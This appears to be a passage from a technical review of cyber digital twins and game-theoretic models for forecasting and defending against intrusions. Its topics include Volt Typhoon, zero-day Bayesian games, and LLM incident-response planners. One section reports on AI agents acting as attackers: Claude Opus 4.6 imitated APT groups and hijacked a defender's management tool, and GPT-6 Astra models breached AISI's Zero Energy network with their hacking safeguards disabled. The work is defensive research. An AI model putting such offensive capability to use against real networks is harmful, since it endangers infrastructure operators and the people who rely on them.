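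The forecast changes with the defence, unlike that of a scripted analysis. A test of this used an invented network of 60 machines and 15 users, with 100 runs for each case. At first, the most common path led from a server through a workstation to the database server. It started with a phishing attack that succeeded 65% of the time, and took two hours on average. After the defender patched some flaws and tightened the firewall, the attacker went through the router instead, succeeded 30% of the time and took four hours. Adding one new flaw to the router then raised the success rate to 90%.

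With 100 runs, the margin of error on a figure such as 65% is about 10 percentage points either way, so the drop to 30% is far outside it. Rare events need more runs, because an intrusion that occurs in 1% of runs has a 37% chance of not appearing at all in 100 runs, but almost none in 1,000. More runs don't correct a wrong input, however. The success probabilities come from databases of known flaws, and the analyst has to decide how likely each of the four strategies is. If half of real intruders are hurried and half are quiet, the forecast should be an average of the two simulations, but those proportions have to come from outside the simulations.

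A fixed strategy also can't discover anything its designer left out. In *A Framework for Proactive Cyber-Resilience*, Sammartino proposes an attacker twin that learns its strategy by reinforcement learning inside the network's twin. The defender would study the paths the attacker uses most, add a countermeasure and retrain the attacker to see how much longer it takes to succeed. This is close to the best-response training in double oracle, and it forecasts what a determined learner would do given the same simulator and reward. Sammartino reports no results for this attacker and lists a formal way of checking such simulations against reality as an open problem.

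### AI agents as attackers

Agents built on large language models don't need a list of strategies, because they read the output of their tools and decide what to try next. A defender can therefore run one in an emulation and watch what it does. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) used such agents to imitate five state-linked hacking groups, usually called advanced persistent threats (APTs). Three were from Russia, one from China and one from North Korea. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a description of each group from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, and set it against an AI defender that had a 30-minute head start. They tested each group on two networks against two defending models, for a total of 20 runs of about six hours each.

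In the company network, all ten runs ended with the attacker in control of between 2 and 12 machines. In a more strictly divided military network, all ten ended in a defender win or a stalemate. Which group the attacker imitated made no difference to who won. In the company network, the stronger defending model lost an average of 4.6 machines per run and the weaker one lost 9.8, largely because it did not change the preset passwords on its security tools. In eight of the ten company runs, the attacker took over the defender's tool for managing computers and issued commands through it.

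Balassone and colleagues compared the techniques each agent used in the company network with the catalogue entry for the group it was imitating. Between 55% and 80% of an agent's techniques appeared in that entry. They conclude that anyone with access to a capable model can now pass for a known group, and that analysts can no longer identify intruders reliably by their techniques.

The second conclusion is better supported than the first. Balassone and colleagues do not report how well each agent matched the groups it was not imitating, so the 55% to 80% match could reflect techniques that many groups share. They also observe that the agents used only 4% to 34% of the techniques in their assigned profiles, and describe the result as too generic to resemble a particular group. They ran each combination only once, so differences between two agents could come from their profiles or from chance.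 In a smaller check with different software and another test network, the distinctive features of two of the five groups reappeared.

All 20 runs began with the same three kinds of action: scanning the network, looking for running services and guessing passwords. This makes early forecasts by group nearly worthless. Suppose a defender thinks each of the five groups equally likely. An opening that all five use equally often leaves each at 20%, however many times it appears. A distinctive later technique is more useful. If one group uses it in 70% of its intrusions and everyone else in 10%, seeing it raises that group's probability from 20% to 64%. But if half of the other intruders are agents imitating the group, and use the technique as often as it does, the probability rises only to 30%. (The percentages are invented for illustration.)

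The agents' similarity could help a defender who forecasts by tool and network instead of by group. A company whose attackers use the same few models can expect scanning, password guessing and an early attempt on its management software, whoever is behind the attack. The evidence comes from one attacking model and one software framework, so other AI attackers may not behave this way. The military network's perfect record also doesn't mean that it is safe, because these runs stopped after six hours. In earlier tests without a defender, an AI attacker took about 48 hours in total to compromise the same network completely, compared with 4 hours for the company network.

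The choice of attacking model matters because models improve so quickly. On The Last Ones, a simulated company network on which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 attack steps, as AISI reported. The first model to finish the network, Claude Mythos Preview, did so in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. Zero Energy, the subject of AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), is much harder, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, as Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports. The results, which AISI published on 1 December, were:

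| OpenAI model | Completed runs that solved Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. According to Constantin, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier networks.

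These costs should change the attacker models in many games. A modeller who finds that most targets aren't worth attacking may have based the attacker's costs on the wages of a skilled team. Low costs also let an attacker keep trying. If a network stops four out of five attempts, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes ten has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. At $168 each, ten attempts cost $1,680. Spending more on one attempt also helps. Across seven earlier AI models, AISI found that raising the computing budget tenfold increased progress by up to 59%.

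The test measured the model's ability under favourable conditions. AISI had switched off the safeguards that restrict hacking in the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A defender who responds to alerts would make the task harder, but nobody measured by how much. In a separate test of finding new flaws in real systems, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports success on 39% of the hard tasks and on none of the hardest class.

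Criminals can soon get the hacking capabilities of leading closed models from models that anyone can download. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's estimate that these open models trail closed ones by four to seven months on hacking tasks, down from six to ten. If that gap held, open models would match GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027, and their safeguards would be easy to bypass. AISI cautions that the estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps. Still, a digital twin that simulates attacks with a year-old AI model probably underestimates the attackers its owner will face.

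### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The score means little without a simple baseline to compare it with, such as the score from always forecasting the event's frequency in past records.

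Suppose the company's records show an even split between the two routes, and the equilibrium forecast is 37.5% for the web server. Of the next ten intruders, three use the web server. The baseline scores 0.25. The equilibrium forecast scores

0.3 × (1 − 0.375)² + 0.7 × (0 − 0.375)² ≈ 0.216,

an improvement of about 14%. If five of the ten had used the web server, it would have scored 0.266 and lost to the baseline. Ten intrusions are clearly too few. If the true rate were exactly 37.5%, the forecast would beat the baseline by 0.0156 per intrusion on average, while the difference for a single intrusion typically varies by 0.121 around that. The average advantage would be twice its standard error only after about 240 intrusions. Most companies will never record that many, so they would have to pool their data or make bolder forecasts about smaller steps, such as which machine an intruder will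 try next.

Acting on a forecast can also make it look wrong. If the defender expects an attack on the web server and guards it more closely, the intruder may attack something else. The forecaster should therefore record the probability in advance, along with the defence it assumes, for example "80% for the workstation if we watch the web server every day", and score it only if that defence was in place.

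Researchers have rarely tested forecasts of what real attackers will do. Baiardi and colleagues tested their attacker twin only in simulation. Balassone and colleagues compared techniques with a catalogue after each run but did not predict any of them, and Aref and colleagues did not score the probabilities they showed to players. Forecasts about software flaws are further along. The public Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the probability that attackers will exploit each catalogued flaw in the next 30 days, and its maintainers compare these probabilities with recorded exploitation. The system estimates whether a flaw will be exploited somewhere in the world, not what an intruder in one network will do next. The logs from all three of Beltz and colleagues' rounds are public. A forecaster could start by using them to predict each participant's next machine and comparing the score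 with that of a forecast that always picks the most popular machine.

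## Testing known and unknown threats

An attacker model lets a defender compare defences against a particular threat. Some of the threat is usually known from past intrusions, but some is not, such as a flaw that only the attacker has found. Lanier and Vorobeychik modelled both parts when they used their CyGym simulator to study Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government attributes to the Chinese state.

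### Volt Typhoon and its simulated network

*Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) reports that the group has attacked infrastructure in Guam and the mainland United States since mid-2021. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners described the group's methods in *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*. The group usually gets in through a flaw in internet-facing equipment, sometimes a zero-day. It then collects administrators' passwords and logs in as they would. After that it does very little except return for fresh passwords, and it had kept its access to some networks for at least five years. CISA concluded that the group is preparing to disrupt services such as water and power in a crisis.

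Volt Typhoon's campaign is still running. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the group has broken into hundreds of infrastructure networks through a quickly changing set of hijacked devices. Some of the breaches may never be discovered, according to The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities*.

CyGym models a network as a set of devices with one-way links that show which device can log in to which. The defender knows each device's configuration, such as its operating system and software versions, but not whether the device is compromised. Devices also generate jobs, each of which needs a certain configuration, takes a certain amount of time and has a value to the defender. A device that can't run a job passes it to a neighbour, and if no neighbour can run it either, the job fails. Any defence that takes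 devices out of use therefore reduces the work the defender can get done.

Many security games give the defender a "detect" action with a fixed chance of success. Lanier and Vorobeychik instead train a detector on the traffic that ordinary jobs produce during a quiet period at the start. They use an isolation forest, which splits the data at random many times and flags points that take only a few splits to separate from the rest. Attacks also produce traffic, so an attacker who moves aggressively is easier to spot. Waiting longer to switch the detector on gives it more training data, but risks teaching it that attack traffic is normal.

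The Volt Typhoon version has 10 Windows servers, with room for up to 20, and each run lasts 30 steps. Three of the servers are domain controllers, which check passwords for the whole network. At the start, the simulator marks a random 40% of the servers as compromised and connects five outside devices that the attacker permanently controls. The game therefore tests how well a defender cleans up an intrusion much more than how well it prevents one. The starting position alone also earns the attacker many points. In the version without zero-day exploits, an attacker who did nothing scored 971 against the defence that Lanier and Vorobeychik computed, compared with 1,328 for their computed attacker.

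### Zero-day exploits as private information

In an ordinary game, both players must know which actions the other has, but a zero-day exploit is by definition an action the defender doesn't know about. Lanier and Vorobeychik therefore use a Bayesian game, which John Harsanyi introduced in 1967. In this type of game, a player can have private information, and the others know only how likely each possibility is.

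The modeller first lists every exploit the attacker might have, describing each by the operating system, application and versions it works on. Before play begins, chance draws one exploit *z* from this list, and only the attacker learns which. Both sides know the probabilities *D*(*z*), which can simply be equal if nobody has better information. The attacker's strategy can depend on *z*, but the defender needs one strategy for all cases and chooses the one with the highest average payoff

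Σ *D*(*z*) × *U*(*z*),

where *U*(*z*) is the defender's expected total if the attacker holds exploit *z*. Suppose the list has ten equally likely exploits, and one upgrade blocks six of them while another blocks three. If the two upgrades cost the same and all ten exploits do equal harm, the defender should install the first, even though there is a 40% chance that it won't help.

Once the attacker uses the zero-day, the defender knows about it and can plan against it for the rest of the game, so it is worth saving for a valuable moment. An attacker with several zero-days could also mislead the defender by choosing which to reveal first. But assuming that the defender always discovers a zero-day when it is used favors the defender, since real victims of Volt Typhoon overlooked the group for years.

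*Cyber Deception against Zero-day Attacks* (2023) and *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) use simpler methods based on an attack graph. The first paper adds one hypothetical flaw at a time to the graph and solves a separate game for each. The defender can't play the resulting strategies, because they depend on knowing where the flaw is, but comparing the games shows which flaw would do the most harm. Testing 20 possible flaws takes 20 games, though finding flaws that are dangerous only in pairs would take another 190. The second paper hides part of the graph from the defender, who may inspect only a random subset of its points, for example 75%, while the attacker can use them all. The defences did worse under this restriction.

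### How the defences compared

The payoffs in the Volt Typhoon game include an immediate gain or loss for each action:

| Player | Action | Immediate payoff per device |
|---|---|---|
| Defender | Clean a device | +0.30 if it was compromised, −0.01 if not |
| Defender | Scan for anomalies, save a checkpoint, or block or unblock a link | −0.50 |
| Defender | Restore the last checkpoint, or upgrade software | −1.00 |
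| Attacker | Take over a device | +1.00, or +10.00 through a domain controller |
| Attacker | Discover a device | +0.10 |

The defender also gains 1 for each completed job. At every step, the defender loses 1 and the attacker gains 1 for each compromised device. Lanier and Vorobeychik rescale these values for each experiment.

They compared the strategies from their DOAR algorithm with three simple defences: random actions, no defence, and a fixed routine that scans every 7 days and resets everything every 30 days. Against the computed attacker, who held one zero-day exploit, the average payoffs were:

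| Defence | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Computed by DOAR | −32 | 612 |
| Random actions | −73 | 645 |
| None | −108 | 954 |
| Fixed scans and resets | −1,500 | 780 |

The fixed routine's large loss has almost nothing to do with the attacker, since the same routine lost about 1,486 with no attack at all. A defender who does nothing loses only 108 even under attack, so the machines compromised at the start can't account for much of the loss either. Nearly all of it must come from the scans and resets themselves, but the listed penalties for them are too small to explain it. If a step is a day, four scans and one reset add up to 3 per device, or 30 for the whole network of 10 devices. Lost work can't explain it either, because in the zero-day runs Lanier and Vorobeychik scaled the value of work down to a hundredth. The rest presumably comes from the rescaling, so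 the gap of almost 1,470 between the computed defence and the fixed routine is mainly a result of how they penalised the routine.

The comparisons with random actions and with no defence are more useful. The computed defence cuts the attacker's gain by 36% compared with no defence, and random actions cut it by 32%. The computed defence is therefore only slightly better than random actions at stopping the attacker. Most of its advantage comes from wasting less on its own actions, which matters to a company with a limited budget.

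The payoffs also favour cleaning devices without scanning them first. The defender gains 0.30 for cleaning a compromised device and loses 0.01 for cleaning a healthy one, so on those figures alone cleaning is worthwhile whenever the chance of compromise is above 3.2%. At the start that chance is 40% for every server. A scan loses the defender 0.50, which is more than the reward for cleaning a compromised device. In the zero-day runs, the work lost while a machine is being cleaned counts for almost nothing. In a real power company, taking a healthy server out of service could do far more harm than scanning it.

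In the game without zero-days, where work has its full value, the defender lost 15 with the computed defence, 38 with no defence and 442 with the fixed routine. The attacker gained 1,328 against the computed defence, 1,274 against no defence and 840 against the fixed routine. The computed defence was best for the defender, but it left the attacker better off than no defence did. This is possible because the game is not zero-sum, and the defender can do well by keeping jobs running while the attacker keeps its foothold. A government worried about sabotage in a future conflict would probably rank the defences in the reverse order.

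Lanier and Vorobeychik report almost no variation in the scores of the computed strategies, with margins of 0.003 or less in nearly every case, even though devices join and leave the network at random. Those margins probably come from repeated tests of one trained pair of strategies, and retraining from scratch might produce a different pair.

### Changing the assumptions

A simulator's main advantage over a record of past attacks is that the modeller can change one assumption and solve the game again. Lanier and Vorobeychik first tried job values of 0.1, 1 and 10. As the value rose, the defender scanned less, because scans and repairs interrupt work. Raising the penalty for defensive actions also reduced scanning, and at the extreme the defender stopped defending.

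This advice follows from the game's assigned cost of 1 per step for a compromised device. An intruder's foothold in a water plant does little harm until somebody uses it, but the harm may then be enormous. If the intruder has a 1 in 1,000 chance at each step of causing an outage that costs 10,000, that adds 10 per step to the expected cost, ten times what the game assigns. A defender who left this out would abandon the defence much too soon.

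On larger networks, the share of compromised devices rose and the defender again scanned less. Lanier and Vorobeychik explain that one scan covers a smaller part of a large network, so it is less likely to find anything. The attacker also earned less per device because it had to search longer for a domain controller. The scanning result depends on each scan covering a limited number of devices. A company with monitoring software on every machine can check them all at once, so its scans don't become less effective as the network grows.

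The last test varied the number of possible zero-day exploits. When the number of flaws in the network stayed the same, adding possible exploits helped the defender, because the one the attacker drew was less likely to work on any given machine. When the number of flaws grew along with the number of possible exploits, the attacker did better and the defender had to act more often.

In both cases, learning about one of the exploits helped the defender most when the list was short, which Lanier and Vorobeychik found surprising in the second case. If that exploit is chosen at random from the list, one reason is that it has a one in two chance of being the attacker's on a list of two, but only a one in ten chance on a list of ten. Learning which exploit the attacker actually has, however, could help more on a long list, where the defender is less likely to guess it.

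None of these variations makes the simulated attacker behave much like Volt Typhoon. The simulated attacker earns income from every device it holds and a bonus for each new one, so it does best by spreading quickly within its 30 steps. The real group is patient and seldom uses malware once inside. CISA reports that in some cases it may have used stolen passwords only during working hours to avoid triggering alerts. CyGym captures part of this behavior, since its links represent valid logins and an attacker who holds a domain controller succeeds with every later exploit. But the simulated attacker can only probe, exploit or wait. It also faces a detector trained on clean traffic, which a company can't be sure it has if an intruder may have been in its network for five years.

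### A route that monitoring misses

The route game can show when an unknown threat should change the defender's plan. Suppose that with probability *t* the attacker has a third way in, such as a supplier's remote connection that the company has forgotten. A successful attack by this route causes a loss of 7. Monitoring misses it, but other precautions stop one attempt in five, so the expected loss is 7 × 0.8 = 5.6. Against the defender's usual mixture, either known route gives the attacker only 3.75, so an attacker who has the third route will use it.

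This is a small Bayesian game with two possible attackers. At equilibrium, the attacker without the third route chooses between the web server and the workstation as before. The defender still watches the web server 70.8% of the time, because dividing the watching time differently does nothing to the third route. The expected loss rises to

3.75(1 − *t*) + 5.6*t* = 3.75 + 1.85*t*.

The company could instead spend the monitoring money on segmenting its database into separately protected parts, so that an intruder can't reach all of it at once. Suppose this caps the expected loss at 4.0, whatever route the attacker takes. If the attacker certainly has no third route, monitoring is better by 0.25. The two plans are equal when 3.75 + 1.85*t* = 4.0, or *t* ≈ 13.5%, and above that segmentation is better.

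Nobody can give the company a precise value for *t*, the chance of a forgotten or unknown route, but it only has to judge whether *t* is above or below 13.5%. That threshold depends heavily on the estimated cap for segmentation. With a cap of 3.8, the company should segment whenever *t* exceeds 2.7%, but with a cap of 4.5, only when *t* exceeds 40.5%. Testing the segmented database in the twin may therefore be a better use of time than debating *t*. The comparison leaves out mixed plans, such as segmenting the most sensitive records and keeping some of the monitoring.

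The decision also depends on how soon the defender discovers the third route. Suppose the company expects three attacks and, as in CyGym, learns of the route the first time somebody uses it. If it can then close the route at no cost, it loses 11.25 + 1.85*t* over the three attacks with monitoring and 12 with segmentation, so the threshold rises to 40.5%. If the company never notices how the intruder got in, the extra loss recurs with each attack and the threshold stays at 13.5%. The lower threshold is safer against a group that stays hidden for years.

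### When every candidate model is wrong

A Bayesian defender doesn't know which possibility is true but assumes the true one is on its list, and that assumption may also fail. *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the NotPetya attack as an example. Researchers at first took the malware for a variant of a known ransomware program, so many organisations responded as they would to criminals who wanted money. The malware was actually built to destroy data, and the mistake delayed effective responses.

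Hammar and colleagues call a model misspecified when the defender gives the true model a probability of zero. Their method, conjectural online learning, revises the model while the game is going on. Each player has a set of conjectures, meaning candidate models, with a probability for each. The defender also has conjectures about how many steps ahead the attacker plans. At every step the defender does the following:

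1. It observes the alerts and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, so that conjectures which made those alerts likely gain weight.
2. It draws one conjecture at random according to the new probabilities, and treats it as true for the moment.
3. It updates its belief about how many servers the attacker has taken over.
4. It works out what the attacker would do next if the conjecture were right.
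5. It simulates its own options a few steps ahead, assumes that it will follow a simple standard strategy afterwards, and takes the first action of the best plan. This is called rollout.

One of their experiments, which uses two conjectures about alerts, shows why the choice of model matters. Under the first conjecture, a client sets off a high-priority alert 5% of the time and an attacker 30% of the time. Under the second, the figures are 30% and 80%. Suppose the defender thinks there is a 10% chance that an address belongs to an attacker, and the address then sets off a high-priority alert. The chance rises to 40% under the first conjecture but only to 23% under the second. With the one-in-three threshold from the earlier isolation example, the defender would act in the first case and wait in the second. The alert is also evidence about which conjecture is right, because its probability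 was 7.5% under the first and 35% under the second. If the defender had considered them equally likely, it should now give the second a probability of 82%.

If no conjecture is right, the same updating favours the one that fits best. Suppose bursts of alerts occur in 30% of steps, but the defender considers only 10% and 40%. After 30 steps, the odds typically favour 40% by about 50 to 1. The defender is then nearly certain of 40% and cannot tell from the probabilities that both conjectures are wrong.

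Hammar and colleagues prove that the probabilities end up on the best-fitting conjectures if the true model stops changing. If the players' strategies also stop changing, they reach a version of the Berk-Nash equilibrium, which the economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo introduced in 2016. In this equilibrium, each player does as well as it can given its conjectures and how far ahead it can plan, and those conjectures fit the evidence as well as any on its list. The conjectures may still be wrong, whereas players in an ordinary equilibrium have correct beliefs about the game.

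The defender's observations depend on how both sides play, so a conjecture can fit them well and still be wrong. A defender who resets every server each night never sees what an intruder would do in the second week of an intrusion. Its model could be badly wrong about patient attackers, and no observation would contradict it until the defender stopped the resets. Hammar and colleagues also prove that rollout never does worse than the standard strategy, but this guarantee applies to the performance that the conjecture predicts. Actual performance may be worse if the conjecture is wrong.

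The method was tested on a game with up to 64 servers, using about 100,000 alert measurements from a running copy of the network. The attacker can try to take over another server or wait, and the defender can restore the servers or wait. When the defender was unsure only whether the attacker planned one or two steps ahead, it identified the correct answer after 5 steps. When it had to decide whether 9 or 12 clients were using the network, it took 18 steps. If the number of clients changed at every step, the probabilities it assigned to each possibility never settled. In another test, every attack succeeded, but the defender considered only success rates from 0% to 80%, and its probabilities settled on the best fit within that range.

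The defender's costs rose as its conjectures became less accurate. But the method was steadier than reinforcement learning in which each side repeatedly learned a best response to the other. With that approach, the two sides kept cycling through strategies, like the players in the route game who keep switching routes.

The time needed depends more on uncertainty about the attacker than on uncertainty about the network:

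| Conjectures about the attacker's planning | Conjectures about the game | Minutes to settle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 6.7 |
| 8 | 1 | 137.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 12.9 |
| 1 | 192 | 29.9 |
| 4 | 192 | 194.6 |

The computation needed to simulate an attacker grows exponentially with the number of steps the attacker plans ahead. Fictitious play took about 4,800 minutes on the same problem, but Hammar and colleagues caution against a direct comparison because it computes a different equilibrium and assumes a correct model.

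Only one test took place on the running copy. It used the two conjectures about alerts from the example, and the network switched from the first to the second after 50 steps. The test compared the learning defender with two fixed Snort rules, one that blocked traffic setting off high-priority alerts and one that blocked traffic setting off medium-priority alerts. The defender spared clients about as well as the high-priority rule, stopped attacks about as well as the medium-priority rule, and adapted when the alerts changed. But both true models were on its list, so the test shows only that the method can detect a switch between two known situations. The evidence for cases where every model on the list is wrong all comes from simulation.

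### Moves that the model has no place for

Conjectural online learning can correct a number, such as the rate of alerts or the attacker's chance of success, but it can't add a new kind of action. Hammar and colleagues fix the actions in advance and assume that every observation has some chance of occurring under at least one conjecture. If every conjecture rules out what the defender observes, Bayes' rule divides zero by zero and gives no updated probability. An attacker who quietly altered the company's records could avoid even this signal. The state in their game is the number of compromised servers, so a falsified record would not change it, and the defender's model would keep updating as usual.

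The Bayesian approach has the same limit, because the attacker draws the zero-day from a list. In CyGym, every exploit on the list takes over a device with a certain configuration, so adding more exploits would not cover an employee who copies files with their own account. Even the third route in the route game can affect the defender's plan only because someone wrote it into the game with a loss of 5.6.

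The emulation half of a twin goes a little further because it runs real software, which can contain flaws that nobody has listed. An AI attacker may find some of them, as models did when they broke into AISI's Zero Energy network without a planted way in. Modellers can then add these discoveries to the game as new actions. But the emulation can't reveal a supplier's connection that is missing from the copy, or an employee who gives a caller a password.

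A defender can still estimate the damage a missing move might do by leaving out a known one. For example, the modeller could remove stolen passwords from the attacker's list of moves, compute a defence, and then let a simulated attacker use stolen passwords against it. Repeating this for each known kind of attack shows which defences hold up when the list is incomplete. A defence that limits the damage after any break-in, such as segmentation or an offline backup, should do better in this test than one that monitors particular routes. The test can't show how likely a missing move is, and the next unknown attack may be worse than any of the known ones the modeller removed.

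## Choosing a response while an attack is under way

During an incident, defenders have to work out what an intruder has done, limit the damage and restore the affected machines. A twin can help with each of these tasks, but only if it produces results in time for defenders to use them.

Suppose monitoring raises an alarm about a web shop's web server. The defender thinks there is an 80% chance that the intruder holds only that server and a 20% chance that the intruder has also reached the customer database. Isolating the web server for the two hours that recovery will take costs 4 in lost sales, and isolating both machines costs 9. If the intruder has reached the database and the database stays connected, the theft costs 30. Isolating only the web server costs 4 + 0.2 × 30 = 10 on average, which is more than 9, so the defender should isolate both.

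The defender could also run both versions of the attack in the copy and see which one leaves the traces found in the real logs. If the replay identified the right version, the expected loss would be 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 9 = 5, a reduction of 4. But if each minute of waiting with everything connected adds 0.2 to the expected loss, a replay that takes more than 20 minutes isn't worth waiting for. It is better to isolate both machines immediately, replay the attack, and reconnect the database if it is clean. With a 20-minute replay, the expected loss is 1.5 for the first 20 minutes plus five-sixths of 5 for the remaining time, or about 5.7 in total.

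### Reconstructing the attack

Real replays are less decisive. In *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference*, Gao, Chen and Li (2026) tested one on an emulated company network of about 33 components, adapted from Hammar's CSLE platform. They further trained a language model small enough to run on the company's own hardware, using about 68,000 past incidents. The model reads the alerts and a description of the network, then lists the attacker's likely steps and the machine each step targeted.

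The twin carries out those steps. A program then compares the copy with the real network: which machines are affected, what access the intruder has, which services are running, which alerts appeared and which routes are open. If they differ, the model receives a list of the differences and revises its account once. Gao, Chen and Li tested this on three attacks, with 20 attempts at each. On average, the model named this share of the true attack steps:

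| Attack | Before the replay | After one revision |
|---|---|---|
| Novice (5 steps) | 50% | 60% |
| Experienced (5 steps) | 76% | 87% |
| Expert (4 steps) | 100% | 100% |

Most of the improvement on the experienced attack came from one step, in which the intruder gained administrator rights on a machine. The model identified this step in 15% of attempts before the replay and 65% afterwards. The novice attack was the hardest to reconstruct, possibly because three of its five steps were similar password-guessing attacks on different services.

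A replay can show that an account of an attack is wrong only if the attack it describes would leave different traces from the real one. It can't distinguish between two attacks that look the same in the logs, or reveal a step that left no trace.

### Planning the recovery

Once the system has an account of the attack, a planner decides which machine to recover first. It starts with the machines most likely to be compromised, tries different orders for the top three, and simulates how long the others would have to wait. If one machine takes 2 minutes to recover and another takes 10, recovering the faster one first means the next machine waits 2 minutes instead of 10. The calculation gives every machine equal weight, so it doesn't prioritize a customer database over a test server.

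Each machine then goes through six stages: containing the attack, assessing it, preserving evidence, removing the intruder, closing the weakness and restoring service. At each point the language model proposes two possible next actions and generates two possible continuations of the recovery after each. A second, larger model turns the actions into commands. The twin checks that the machines, files and services named in the commands exist, runs the commands, and checks that they had the intended effect. Every option starts from the same saved state of the copy. The planner rejects any option that includes a failed command and picks the fastest of the rest.

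Gao, Chen and Li compared the system with three leading general models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8:

| Attack | Recovery success, system | Recovery success, best general model | Planning time, system | Planning time, general models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 90% | 72% | 80 minutes | 29–34 minutes |
| Experienced | 88% | 67% | 103 minutes | 71–83 minutes |
| Expert | 86% | 60% | 107 minutes | 77–90 minutes |

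A recovery counts as a success if it completes all six stages and its commands pass the twin's checks, which the system also uses to choose its plans. The system's success rate was highest on the novice attack, where it missed 40% of the attack steps even after the revision. The success rate therefore shows that the commands work in the twin, but not that the plan reached every machine the intruder had touched.

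The other system published in August 2026 also uses the twin to choose the order of recovery. In *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning*, Gao, Li and Hammar (2026) ask the language model for ten accounts of the attack and keep the techniques that appear in more than half of them. They try those techniques repeatedly between connected servers in the emulation to estimate how often each step succeeds. A fast simulator then uses the resulting attack graph and its probabilities to compare recovery orders. The simulator lets the intrusion spread while the defender works and gives more weight to important servers, so a server that links two compromised parts of the network may be recovered first.

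The test network had five servers, and the three attacks compromised three, four and five of them. Gao, Li and Hammar ran each method 50 times. Their system recovered the network in about 90% of runs, while four general models each did so in less than 75%. Two earlier response systems built on language models, IRCopilot and LLM-IR, recovered it in 50% to 65%. LLM-IR also looks ahead with a language model but does not check its plans in a twin, so the gap between it and the new system is the best evidence that checking helps.

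In a separate test, another AI model judged 128 of the language model's 150 proposed actions (85%) to be as effective as the recorded ones. If mistakes were independent, a six-step recovery would avoid them all only about 39% of the time, so checking each action seems important. The twin catches commands that fail or have the wrong effect. It is less useful when the model's assessment of the attack is wrong, which Gao, Li and Hammar list as a main limitation. In the three-server attack, for example, the model estimated only a 58% chance that each of the two untouched servers was safe.

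The system's commands also ran 15.1% faster than those of the general models, but this figure excludes planning, the language model's running time and the checks in the twin. The excluded time can be much longer than the time saved. On the novice attack, the commands from Gao, Chen and Li's system finished 23 seconds sooner than those of the fastest general model, but planning took 51 minutes longer.

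Neither system solves a game. In Gao, Chen and Li's model, the intruder does nothing during a recovery, and a recovered machine stays safe. In the five-server system, the attack spreads with fixed probabilities, whatever the defender does. A real intruder who sees one machine go offline may hurry to steal data from another, so a planner that leaves out this reaction will underestimate the danger of a slow, visible recovery.

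### Planning time and the intruder's pace

The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminal intruders took an average of 29 minutes in 2025 to move from the first machine they entered to another. The fastest took 27 seconds, and in one case data theft began within four minutes. Ransomware can finish encrypting files in under five minutes, according to *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026). Gao, Chen and Li's planning takes 80 to 107 minutes, about three to four times the 29-minute average, not counting the time needed to infer and replay the attack.

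The comparison is a little unfair, because the planning time covers the whole recovery and the defender could apply each step as soon as it passes its check. Running checks in parallel would also save time. If the four imagined continuations ran one after another and took up all the planning time, running them in parallel would cut it to between 20 and 27 minutes, which is still too slow for the fastest intruders.

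Defenders can instead prepare strategies in advance. Hammar's belief thresholds took hours to train, but applying one fits easily into a 30-second step. However, a prepared strategy covers only the attacks and actions in its model, while a live planner can write commands for situations the model leaves out. In the web shop, a prepared rule could isolate both machines within seconds, and the slower planner could then work out how to restore them.

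Prepared strategies also go out of date when the network changes. Military networks are an extreme case because machines constantly join and leave them. *Learning Adaptive Defense Strategies* (Sayed, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could replace the game solver on such networks. In its game, the defender places one decoy on a link, and the attacker chooses a path from an entry point to a valuable machine. Whenever a machine leaves, the paths may change and the defender has to solve the game again.

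Sayed and colleagues generated about 3,000 such games on networks of 8 to 25 machines and solved each with a standard optimisation program. They trained six open language models on about 1,000 of the solutions and tested them on 1,524 others. The table shows the defender's average loss against an attacker who responds perfectly. The lowest possible average loss is 364.

| Method | Average loss | Time per decision | Usable answers |
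|---|---|---|---|
| Solver | 373 | 0.1 seconds | 100% |
| Best trained model (Mistral 7B) | 581 | 2.8 seconds | 72% |
| Equal chance for every placement | 844 | Almost none | 100% |
| Best untrained commercial model | 875 | 1.3 seconds | 57% |

Training helped a great deal, but at these sizes the trained models were no faster than the solver. The best one was 28 times slower, its loss was 56% higher, and more than a quarter of its answers were not valid sets of probabilities.

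The average also combines two very different cases. When the departing machine was on no attack path, the model's loss exceeded the minimum by only 91, but in those cases the old decoy strategy is still optimal, so the defender doesn't need a new one. When the machine was on an attack path, the excess was 433, hardly better than the 451 from giving every placement an equal chance. The test may also overstate the models' performance, because Sayed and colleagues split the games at random, so a model could train on one version of a network and be tested on another.

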